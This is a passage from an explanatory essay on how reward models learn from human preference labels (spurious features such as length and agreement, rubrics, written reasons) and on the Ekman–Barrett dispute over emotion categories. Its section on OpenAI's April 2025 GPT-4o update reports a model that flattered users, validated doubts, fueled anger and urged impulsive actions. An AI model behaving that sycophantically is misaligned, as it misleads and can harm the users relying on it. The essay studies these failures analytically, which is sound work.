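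The model's final weights depend on details of training. In a simple model like this one, training starts with weights of zero and changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two replies. If the network's internal representation makes the difference in warmth twice as large as the difference in correctness, warmth gets twice the weight. Since the difference it multiplies is also twice as large, warmth accounts for four fifths of the gap in score, and a warm, wrong reply scores 1.3 points higher than a cold, correct one. Something like this is plausible for the leave example, because condolences are easier to detect in the text than a mistake about the contract.

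If annotators also see a pair of correct replies that differ only in warmth, and label it a tie, the loss is lowest when the weight on warmth is zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses tied pairs for training based on how much they affect a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

Real features overlap less neatly than this. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an experiment that adds the same sycophantic phrase to the start of 80% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions are independent, the phrase appears only in the chosen reply in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected reply in 4%. A reward model that used only the phrase, and guessed when both replies or neither contained it, would match 80% of the labels. The paper proposes training separate internal representations for features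 that determine quality and features that don't, which reportedly makes scores much less sensitive to the features that don't.

### What people's choices reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured which features of a response are associated with high ratings. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person rated up to four responses to the same prompt, which allowed comparisons within a conversation.

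Length mattered most. With the other measured features held constant, responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. Similarity to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may be partly right, since a longer answer has room for more facts, but a high rating for accuracy can partly reflect length.

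*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, from "spurious" ones that only correlate with people's preferences, such as length and formatting. A developer can't separate the two using preference labels alone. Warmth, for example, may be part of a good answer to someone whose father has just died but may be irrelevant to someone asking about a tax form.

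Agreement with the user is a good example because it is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. Its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

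| Pairs | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference also comes from cases where the user was right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn to reward agreement in general, just as the model in the two-feature example can learn to reward warmth.

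The Arena figure for invalid moral claims reflects a different problem, because voters did tend to prefer responses that endorsed them. Even a reward model that perfectly separated agreement from validity would learn to reward the endorsement. More detailed labels would reveal that preference, but a developer would still have to decide whether to train on it.

Correcting one feature at a time may not work either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so a penalty on length can shift the pressure to others, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. In the two-feature example, forcing the weight on warmth to zero gives the right answer because correctness is the only other feature. If the correct replies were also the ones that agreed with the user, the weight could move to agreement instead.

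### Regressing scores on features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for these features in a trained reward model. They took the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text as having or lacking 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a model might learn by accident. They then fitted the reward scores to the features:

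score = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Here α is a separate constant for each prompt, so the regression compares texts that share a prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. The team compared two versions of a small open reward model, one of which was trained on HH-RLHF in addition to other data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 without HH-RLHF to 2.09 with it, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the dataset therefore seems to have taught the model mostly what it was supposed to, though eloquent text still earned extra points.

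The reward model still gave the rejected reply a higher score in 26% of pairs. This figure is a share of all 160,800 pairs, although the paper's abstract seems to apply it only to parts of the dataset where AI labelers disagreed with people. In 18% of pairs, both versions of the model disagreed with the human choice. In the other 8%, the version trained without HH-RLHF agreed with the human choice, but the version trained on HH-RLHF did not.

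Some of the labels are doubtful, so it would be wrong to read the 26% as an error rate. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human annotator on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got "wrong", and on 86% of the pairs that both got right. These rates presumably leave out pairs where GPT-4 Turbo chose neither response, since Revel and colleagues report that it found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the dataset. An annotator still had to pick a winner in those pairs, perhaps by tone or length.

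To test how much style matters, the team had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and a change in a reply's sentiment raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12 or 13%. So the model was somewhat sensitive to tone, but tone doesn't explain most of the original 26% disagreement.

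Like the reward model it examines, the regression can't identify which of two features raises the score if the two nearly always occur together. The team dropped features that the others predicted too well. Some feature labels also changed when a different AI model assigned them.

### Conflicting pairs and better labels

Conflicting preferences can make a reward model rely more on irrelevant features. If half the pairs favor the warm reply and half the cold one, the best weight on warmth is zero, and the model can lower its loss only by using other features that happen to predict the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious correlations with features such as text format. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, so it is tentative.

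Their main results show that a single verdict per pair can work much better than the two-feature example suggests. On RM-Bench, the earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters picked the better reply 71.9% of the time when both replies were equally well styled, but only 42.1% of the time, below chance, when the worse reply was better styled. The new model with 8 billion parameters scored 95.0% and 86.5% in the same two cases. The team trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs, which they had selected with the help of human annotators and AI judges. With better pairs and more accurate labels, a reward model can evidently learn to separate substance from style even if nobody's reasons are recorded.

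A smaller experiment suggests what made the human labels better. Starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks, the team added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| Also a list of desired qualities and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, with rules for using them | 74.2 |

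Written criteria added 0.7 points, hardly more than the differences of up to 0.6 between the three subsets of data. Fact-checking tools added 2.1 points, presumably because annotators noticed more errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

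The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company had found these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and a thumbs up doesn't show whether someone liked a reply because it was right or because it took their side.

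The update also changed ChatGPT's memory (what it retains about a user) and included fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal but 4 points above it on the thumbs data. Adding the thumbs score at a weight of 0.2 leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.2 points, but raising the weight to 0.3 puts the flattering reply ahead by the same amount.

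The company's checks missed the problem partly because some of them used similar labels. In a trial that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new model. People who enjoy being agreed with would favor a sycophantic model in that trial for the same reason they reward it in training. The model also did well on other tests of its behavior, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

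It is still unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. An earlier, shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the longer one attributes it to several changes and describes this as an early assessment. Neither post reports the weights of the signals or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

The role of memory is also uncertain. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. That makes memory a more plausible contributor, but it doesn't show whether memory contributed in this update.

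### Separate scores for separate attributes

An obvious remedy is to ask for several ratings instead of one. The annotator scores each reply for warmth, correctness and so on, and the reward model learns to predict each score. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer then combines them:

total = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

In the letter example, reply A scored 5 for warmth and 2 for correctness, while B scored 1 and 5. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 6. If correctness counts double, B wins by 11 to 9. Separate ratings therefore let the developer change the weights without collecting new labels, but they don't determine what the weights should be.

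Good comparisons of reward models with and without attribute scores are scarce. ArmoRM adds attribute scores to an older reward model, FsfairX. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM averaged 67.4 across seven benchmarks and FsfairX averaged 67.5, with ArmoRM ahead on two and behind on five. Attribute scores don't guarantee a better reward model, but the two models may differ in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the scores are useless.

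One reason may be that people don't score attributes independently. Someone who likes a reply may rate everything about it highly. When Chen and colleagues averaged people's ratings of each chatbot on seven attributes, the averages had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.92, so they carried much less information than seven independent measures would.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric lists in advance what a good reply to a prompt must contain. Its author may be a person or an AI model, and an AI judge usually does the scoring. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which deals with image tasks, the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 three times. The system keeps the median, and the reward is the weighted sum over all criteria.

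A rubric for the letter might give 2 points for acknowledging the death, 3 for drafting an email to the employer and 5 for asking only for the leave in the contract. Reply A scores 5 and reply B scores 8. If whoever wrote the rubric hadn't checked the contract and had left out the third criterion, A would win by 5 to 3. A rubric is also a set of categories, and anything its writer didn't think of has no effect on the reward.

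*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fits the weights of rubric criteria to preference pairs, so a developer can see how much each criterion contributed to a verdict. This is more transparent than a single score from a neural network. But if the warm replies in those pairs were also the correct ones, the pairs won't show how to divide the weight between warmth and correctness.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that single-score rewards fail in practice because they "must fail in theory", while rubrics preserve the separate dimensions. This claim is too strong, because rubric scores also end up as a single number. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that single-score reward models lost much more accuracy on hard pairs than its rubric-based judge. On RewardBench 2, however, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which gives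 one score, averaged 84.1, while LMUnit, a rubric-based model with 72 billion parameters, averaged 82.1. LMUnit scored higher in the benchmark's ties category, 90.1 to 81.2.

Training against a rubric can also reward a model for satisfying the criteria in unhelpful ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something. Longer responses satisfied more of these criteria, so rubrics can bring back the length bias they were supposed to remove. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this problem by having a separate judge compare responses without seeing the rubric. Its redesigned rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in all three training runs, though the gains ranged from 1.3 to 5.2 points.

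The wording of a criterion can also bring back sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote pairs of rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness, then trained a small language model on each. The models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions, so the increase shows a possible effect of rubrics rather than a typical one.

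### Written reasons

Annotators can also explain their choice in a sentence, such as "A gets the leave wrong". A plain Bradley-Terry model does not use that sentence. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a way to use such reasons in reward learning for robots. The system represents recordings of a robot's behavior and the written reasons as vectors in the same space, so each reason defines a direction. Training uses that direction to separate what the annotator cared about from features that merely occurred alongside it.

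In the two-feature example, adding the reason "because it's correct" would move the weight from warmth to correctness without any new pairs. The paper reports that its reward models relied significantly less on irrelevant features than the best existing methods, and that reasons learned on one task carried over to others.

This works only if people know why they chose, and Chen and colleagues found that they do so only in a limited sense. PRISM participants had rated how much each attribute contributed to their choice. These ratings closely tracked how good they thought the response was on that attribute, with a standardized association of 0.55. The ratings were barely associated with measurable differences between the responses (0.03 for the text feature meant to match the attribute and 0.05 for length). Someone who says she chose a response because it was informative is probably reporting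 her impression accurately, but may not realize that its length helped create that impression.

### Criteria in the annotator's own words

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators choose the criteria. An annotator watches two recordings of a robot, names the respects in which they differ, such as speed or carefulness, and picks a winner for each. One reward model learns all the criteria by reading the recording together with the text of the criterion. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss added up over the criteria for a pair:

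loss = −Σ log σ( r(y⁺ | l) − r(y⁻ | l) )

where l is a criterion in words, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the recordings that won and lost on it. Because the model reads the text, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar, which a fixed list of attributes would not allow.

The robot's control model trains on recordings tagged with a separate score for each criterion, not a combined total, and at test time a user specifies the scores she wants. In one simulated task, the training recordings included fast movements to a left peg but only slow ones to a right peg. The robot learned to move quickly to the right peg, and the same model could also send it left on request.

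Across four real tasks, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method and task. But annotators gave about five labels per pair in the toast task, so some of the gain could come from having more labels. The simulated tests do include a version of the single-preference method with the same number of comparisons. When the robot had to put two objects in the right containers, it succeeded 84% of the time with freeform criteria and 79% with single preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. In the peg task, freeform criteria scored 1.19 for speed and success combined, compared with 0.73 for single preferences.

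The advantage seems largest when a task combines goals that a user may want to trade off. It may also depend on keeping the scores separate during training. Success in the container task fell to 18% when the team averaged the scores and used a different training method, but either or both changes could have caused the drop.

Annotators took about half as long per label as with single preferences, because they had to watch each pair only once. At five labels per pair, each pair still takes roughly two and a half times as long. Someone also has to merge similar criteria and decide which ones the robot should optimize. The toast task alone produced 41 different labels.

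### Do people reward what they say matters?

Instead of choosing the weights themselves, developers could ask people how much each attribute matters to them. PRISM participants had answered this question before they saw any responses, so Chen and colleagues could test whether people who give an attribute high priority also reward it more.

The answer depended on how the team measured the attribute. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety or the density of numbers and names for factuality. How highly people prioritized an attribute made almost no difference to how much they rewarded these features. The team then scored each chatbot by how other participants had perceived it on the attribute. With this measure, people who gave an attribute a higher priority gave better ratings to chatbots that others considered strong on it. The average effect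 was 0.85 rating points for each standard deviation of priority, compared with 0.00 for the text features in the same analysis.

Part of this effect could reflect a general impression of quality, since chatbots that did well on one attribute usually did well on all of them. A smaller effect of 0.29 points remained after the team removed each chatbot's average across attributes. The perception scores may also work better partly because they pool many people's judgments, which makes them less noisy.

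Raters' stated priorities gave little information about length, the feature that mattered most in the ratings. Their concrete comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the team counted only earlier requests.

Neither participants' stated priorities nor their comments from other conversations helped much to predict individual choices. A model of the average participant put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Letting stated priorities change the weights on text features lowered this by 0.23 percentage points, while using the comments raised it by 0.13. A better model of the average participant, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, mostly too few to estimate personal weights reliably, so longer histories might make such statements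 more useful.

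## Basic or constructed emotions: a dispute about which categories exist

Ratings, rubrics and written criteria all depend on well-chosen categories. Psychologists have argued about emotion categories for more than a century. If anger is a distinct state with its own facial expression, an annotator who sees that expression and writes "anger" has detected something that existed before she named it. If people learn to use the word "anger" for episodes that have little else in common, her label depends much more on her culture, the situation and the list of words in front of her.

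The psychologist Paul Ekman was the leading advocate of basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions are innate kinds, each with a characteristic expression and bodily response. Its best-known critic, Lisa Feldman Barrett, defends constructionism, the view that people assemble emotions from more general ingredients using learned concepts.

### Ekman's basic emotions

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, uses "basic" to mean that there are separate emotions that differ in important ways, and that evolution shaped them to deal with recurring problems such as danger or the loss of a companion. An emotion begins when a fast and often unconscious appraisal matches the current event to one of these problems. The person's face, body and thoughts then change together, usually for a few seconds. Someone who reports twenty minutes of anger has probably had a series of short episodes.

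Each basic emotion is a family of related states. Annoyance and fury, for example, both belong to the anger family. Ekman and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 angry expressions, which share lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Evolution may supply most of this common theme, while learning and circumstances add the variations. Ekman does not think the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

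This leads to several predictions. People everywhere should make and recognize the same expressions for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, and perhaps for surprise and contempt. Each emotion that prepares the body for a particular action should have its own pattern of bodily changes, such as changes in heart rate and blood flow. In anger, for example, blood goes to the hands, which would help in a fight. Ekman doesn't expect such a pattern for enjoyment or surprise, which call for no particular action, but he thinks every basic emotion must have its own pattern of brain activity. He describes all this as more of a research agenda than a theory, and says his claims about the brain go far beyond the data.

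Ekman accepts large cultural differences in what provokes an emotion and in when people hide it. He sees no reason why everyday words should match the basic emotions exactly. Grief isn't on his list, because he treats it as a "plot", a situation in which several emotions occur.

Ekman (1999) writes in *Facial Expressions* that it would have counted against universality if most people in one country had called a face angry and most people in another had called the same face afraid. By his own account of the brain, failing to find emotion-specific activity there would be just as serious a problem.

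### Barrett's constructed emotions

Barrett came to the subject through a problem with labels. In an interview, *Lisa Feldman Barrett* (Scarantino, 2014), she describes eight failed attempts, in her first years as a graduate student, to reproduce a standard finding that people feel depressed when they fall short of their own ideals and anxious when they fall short of other people's. Most participants had reported feeling both anxious and depressed or neither, so the two ratings carried almost the same information.

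In her theory, "anger" names a varied population of episodes that need not share any single feature. The brain builds each episode using general-purpose systems, such as those for attention, memory and sensing the body's internal state. Learned concepts give the episode its meaning as anger, fear or something else. Episodes in the same category may share little more than a goal. If the goal of anger is to overcome an obstacle, scowling may help with one person and smiling with another.

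Barrett therefore predicts that faces, bodies and brains will vary widely within each emotion, and that cultures will divide emotions up differently. Evidence against her view would be a "fingerprint", a pattern that appears in most cases of one emotion and seldom in others, whatever the person's culture. She says researchers have searched for more than a century without finding one. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticizes her own account of emotion, arguing that its emphasis on sensing the body conflicts with the evidence and that it neglects rewards and punishments.

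An angry person can smile under either theory, so a smile doesn't show which theory is right. Ekman attributes the smile to something other than the anger, such as a "display rule", a learned habit of managing one's face around other people. For Barrett, the smile may be as much a part of that instance of anger as a scowl is of another.

### The studies in New Guinea

By the late 1960s, Ekman and others had begun showing photographs of posed expressions to people in many countries and asking them to choose the best match from a list of six to ten emotion words. Ekman later combined the results from 21 literate countries. A majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the six exceptions, the expected word was still the most common choice.

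But these people might have learned the expressions from films and magazines. In 1967 Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to study the South Fore, most of whom had met few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph or a film. A translator told each person a short story, and the person pointed to the face they thought matched it. Adults chose from three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table summarizes the adults' results, and each range covers several sets of photographs. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results in full.

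| Story | Chose the expected face |
|---|---|
| Happiness: friends have come | 86–100% |
| Anger: about to fight | 82–87% |
| Sadness: a child or mother has died | 69–87% |
| Disgust: a bad smell, or something disliked | 77–89% |
| Surprise: something new and unexpected | 65–71% |
| Fear, without a surprised face among the options | 64–87% |
| Fear, with a surprised face among the options | 28–52% |

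The high score for happiness is weak evidence, because only one of the three faces was clearly pleasant. The anger story is a better test, because all three people looked unhappy. Of 31 adults, 27 picked the angry face over a frightened one and a sad one. James Russell, another leading critic of Ekman, suggests that people everywhere read only how pleasant a person's state is and how energized they are. Those two cues would rule out the sad face, but anger and fear are both unpleasant and energized, so it's hard to see how people could have told them apart so often.

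Fore participants did poorly on the fear story whenever one of the other faces showed surprise. When the three faces showed fear, surprise and sadness, only 28% of 57 adults chose the frightened one, less than the 33% expected from guessing. Ekman acknowledges that the Fore did not distinguish fear from surprise, though they distinguished both from the other emotions.

The stories also named some of the emotions. The sadness story, for example, ended by saying the person felt very sad. Someone could match "about to fight" to a scowl because the scowl looks threatening, without having a category that corresponds to the English word "anger". Ekman himself thinks a face may be just as likely to convey "he is about to fight" as "he is angry".

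In an earlier study, published in 1969, people chose a word for each photograph. Among those tested in the Fore language, 56% called the sad face angry, while most people in the United States, Brazil and Japan called it sad. Ekman said this kind of reversal would count against universality. He wrote that it had never happened, but he was discussing the 21 literate countries, which don't include the Fore. In the later study, 69 to 87% of Fore adults matched the sad face to the story about a death, even with an angry face among the options. They evidently could connect the face with loss, but whether they did depended on how the researchers asked.

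Critics suspected that Ekman's team had steered people towards the expected answers. His best reply is a study by the anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who thought he was wrong. They used his method with the Dani, an even more isolated people in West Irian, and got nearly identical results. It is therefore unlikely that an enthusiastic researcher steered the answers, though the study doesn't address problems with the method itself.

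### What a list of words adds

Most of these studies used forced choice, in which people had to pick one of the options and could not answer "none of these". This can create agreement. Suppose 100 people see a scowling face and describe it in their own words. Forty say "angry", 25 "frustrated", 20 "concentrating" and 15 "confused". If the researcher offers only six basic emotions, the people who said "frustrated" or "concentrating" may all choose "angry". Agreement then rises from 40% to 85%, even though the 20 people who said "concentrating" saw no emotion.

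Ekman replies that if the words on the list had nothing to do with the faces, people would disagree as much as if they had to choose among nonsense syllables. But Russell (2015), in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, describes experiments with an actual nonsense word. After children and adults had matched several standard faces to standard labels, they tended to choose "pax" as the emotion of an unfamiliar face. They could do this by elimination, without recognizing any emotion in the new face. Agreement on a label is therefore weak evidence when the other labels have already been ruled out. Elimination explains only some of the high scores, as Russell accepts, because people have to match some of the faces before they can rule those labels out.

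Ekman's empirical reply is stronger. In several studies people chose their own words for the faces, and those words resembled the usual labels. Russell and two colleagues, for example, showed faces meant to express six emotions to Greeks, Japanese and English-speaking Canadians. In 17 of the 18 combinations of emotion and group, the most frequent word was the one Ekman expected. In the other, the Japanese group most often called the frightened face surprised.

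However, being the most frequent answer is a weak test of agreement. In the invented example above, "angry" is the most frequent answer even though 60% of people said something else. If researchers count "frustrated" as part of the anger family, agreement rises to 65%, so the result depends on how they group the words. Ekman concedes that two of the earlier studies gave little information about how they grouped them.

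In free sorting, participants group faces without being given emotion words. Barrett's group asked the Himba, a remote community in Namibia, to sort photographs of faces into piles. According to Russell, the study gave weak or no support to the idea that people everywhere interpret these faces in the same way. But the Himba might have been able to recognize anger and still sorted the photographs by something else, such as what each person seemed to be doing. Sorting shows which categories people use unprompted, which may differ from those they can use when a forced-choice test supplies them.

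The situation also affects how people label a face. In one experiment that Russell describes, people read that someone was in a situation likely to cause anger and saw that person make the standard "fear" face. They judged the person to be angry. Russell had expected the face to at least determine whether people thought the emotion was pleasant, but he reports that it did not.

### How often faces match feelings

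Agreement about posed photographs doesn't show how people look when they have an emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the most thorough critique on this point, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) review the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They ask whether expressions are reliable (angry people usually scowl) and specific (people who scowl are usually angry), and whether the findings hold across situations and cultures.

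They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but that expressions vary too much to reveal an emotion reliably. A scowl can also indicate confusion or concentration. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay reposted by Pocket, reports that people in urban cultures make all or part of a scowl in about 35% of angry episodes.

As an invented example, suppose a labeler reviews 100 episodes. People are angry in 20 of them and scowl in 35% of those 20. They also scowl in 10% of the other 80.

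| | Scowl | No scowl |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 7 | 13 |
| Not angry | 8 | 72 |

A scowl is useful evidence because it raises the chance that the person is angry from 20% to 47%. But someone who labels every scowl "anger" will be wrong more often than right, and will miss 13 of the 20 angry episodes. The correlation between scowling and anger in this table is 0.28.

Actual correlations between emotions and their predicted expressions are about the same size. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* summarizes meta-analytic evidence from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation was 0.31, and the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. That percentage depends on how much of the expression has to be present. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, Durán and Fernández-Dols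 (2021) found an average of 13% in studies that measured full expressions with a detailed coding system.

Defenders of basic emotion theory read these numbers differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some studies, including those that followed the same person over time. This is a good argument against the claim that faces and emotions are unrelated, but it is less helpful for labeling individual faces, because an association can be large by the standards of social psychology and still lead to mostly wrong labels, as in the table.

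The two sides even disagree about how to interpret individual studies. Ekman cites his 1994 experiment with Erika Rosenberg as evidence of a strong relationship between expressions and reported feelings. Russell points out that during one film clip, viewers showed the predicted expression with a probability of 0.50 at the moment they reported the emotion, compared with 0.30 at other moments. He adds that a second clip did not reproduce the result and that the analysis left out two other clips.

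Ekman could also say that people were hiding their feelings to follow a display rule, a social norm about which emotions to show. Russell objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because a display rule can explain any case where happiness doesn't cause a smile. The objection fails if researchers specify the rule in advance, as Ekman's team did in one study. Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films, and a hidden camera showed that they made very similar expressions when alone. The team expected the Japanese students to hide more negative feeling in front of an authority figure, and the students did. But the two groups did not differ when a researcher interviewed them between films. Ekman explains that the interview wasn't upsetting enough, which may be true but is much closer to what Russell objects to.

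Some defenders have changed the theory instead. In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange with two critics, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro put the correlation between facial movements and reported feelings at 0.25 to 0.40 and accept that the standard expressions are rarer than researchers had assumed. They add that laboratories seldom provoke strong fear or anger. In their version of the theory, an emotion may show in the voice, posture or touch. They no longer find the word "basic" useful because they think all emotions have distinct profiles and some evolutionary function. They count about 20 well-studied emotions, including gratitude, which people can convey by touch but apparently not by any distinctive facial expression.

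### Looking for fingerprints in the body and brain

Evidence from the body is also disputed. Ekman's team found different patterns of bodily activity for anger, fear and disgust, and repeated the result with the Minangkabau of Western Sumatra. Russell says there is still no generally accepted evidence for such patterns. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* also reports that nobody has found a distinctive pattern for any specific emotion, but cites one review of brain imaging with a different conclusion.

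Computer programs can now often identify an emotion from the pattern of activity in a brain scan. Barrett, whose own group has found such patterns, argues that they don't settle the dispute in Ekman's favor. Suppose that anger, averaged over many episodes, involves brain regions 1 to 4, and fear involves regions 5 to 8. One angry episode activates regions 1 and 2, and another activates regions 3 and 4. A program that compares each episode with the two averages will correctly classify both as anger, although they have no active region in common.

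High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a category has a common core, whether a classifier predicts people's labels from scans, faces or text. Still, a constructionist has to explain why neither angry episode in the example used regions 5 to 8. A learned concept of anger might lead the brain to use some regions rather than others, but so might an innate system that varies more than Ekman expected.

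### Counting emotions: semantic space theory

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner try to settle the choice of categories with large datasets. In *Semantic Space Theory* (2021), they treat emotions as positions in a space and ask how many dimensions the space has, whether words such as "awe" describe it better than general scales such as pleasantness, and whether emotions have sharp boundaries or blend into one another.

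Their best-known study, from 2017, collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos. Some participants chose from a list of 34 emotion words, while others described their feelings freely or used rating scales. To count the dimensions, Cowen and Keltner looked for distinctions that different groups of people made about the same videos. For example, "horror" and "fear" count as separate if one group consistently distinguishes them and a second group divides the same videos in the same way. Words that people use interchangeably are treated as one dimension.

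They found 27 varieties of emotion. Emotion words captured people's reports better than scales for pleasantness and arousal did, but the boundaries were gradual, with anxiety shading into fear, then horror, then disgust. This partly contradicts both older theories, since Ekman expected fewer emotions with clearer boundaries, and Russell gave specific emotions a smaller role because he put pleasantness and energy first. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, later showed the same videos to people in a brain scanner and found that emotion categories predicted brain activity better than general scales did. Barrett's argument about classifiers applies to this result too.

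Later studies extended the method to other cultures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to the videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 21 dimensions in people's reports, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. People in Japan often expressed similar experiences with facial movements of a different intensity. The study also found "massive individual differences" in experience, so a dimension that is similar across countries may still predict one person's reaction poorly.

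*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings in all six countries it covers. Another study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to examine expressions in everyday video (abstract reposted in Bownds, 2020). This method avoids posed photographs and small samples, but it still depends on existing categories, because the program learns which expressions to look for from examples that people have labeled.

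The number 27 needs similar caution. That part of the study used a list of 34 words, so it could not have found more than 34 emotions, and a different list might have produced a different total. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* found that experiences from all three sources shared a structure with only a few dimensions, even though participants rated them on many scales. It suggests that people notice many things about a video, but only a few of them belong to the emotional experience itself.

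Both findings could be correct. If pleasantness and arousal accounted for 80% of the differences in people's ratings, and 25 finer distinctions accounted for the other 20%, a researcher who counted every distinction that people make consistently would report 27 dimensions. A researcher who wanted the simplest description that works in several settings would report two. *Facial expressions elicit multiplexed perceptions of emotion categories and dimensions* found that faces convey both specific emotions and general pleasantness and arousal.

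Constructionists can also accept that people in different countries report similar distinctions. Countries that have a lot of contact with each other may have similar concepts, and the video results show what people call their feelings but not how much of those feelings is innate.

Cowen has a commercial interest in how this dispute is resolved. He founded Hume AI, which sells AI models that analyze speech, and the company's website lists papers on semantic space theory alongside its products. Such a business benefits if faces and voices express many distinct emotions that software can measure. Replication by people outside the company is therefore more valuable, though Cowen's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong.

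### Are the two camps discussing different things?

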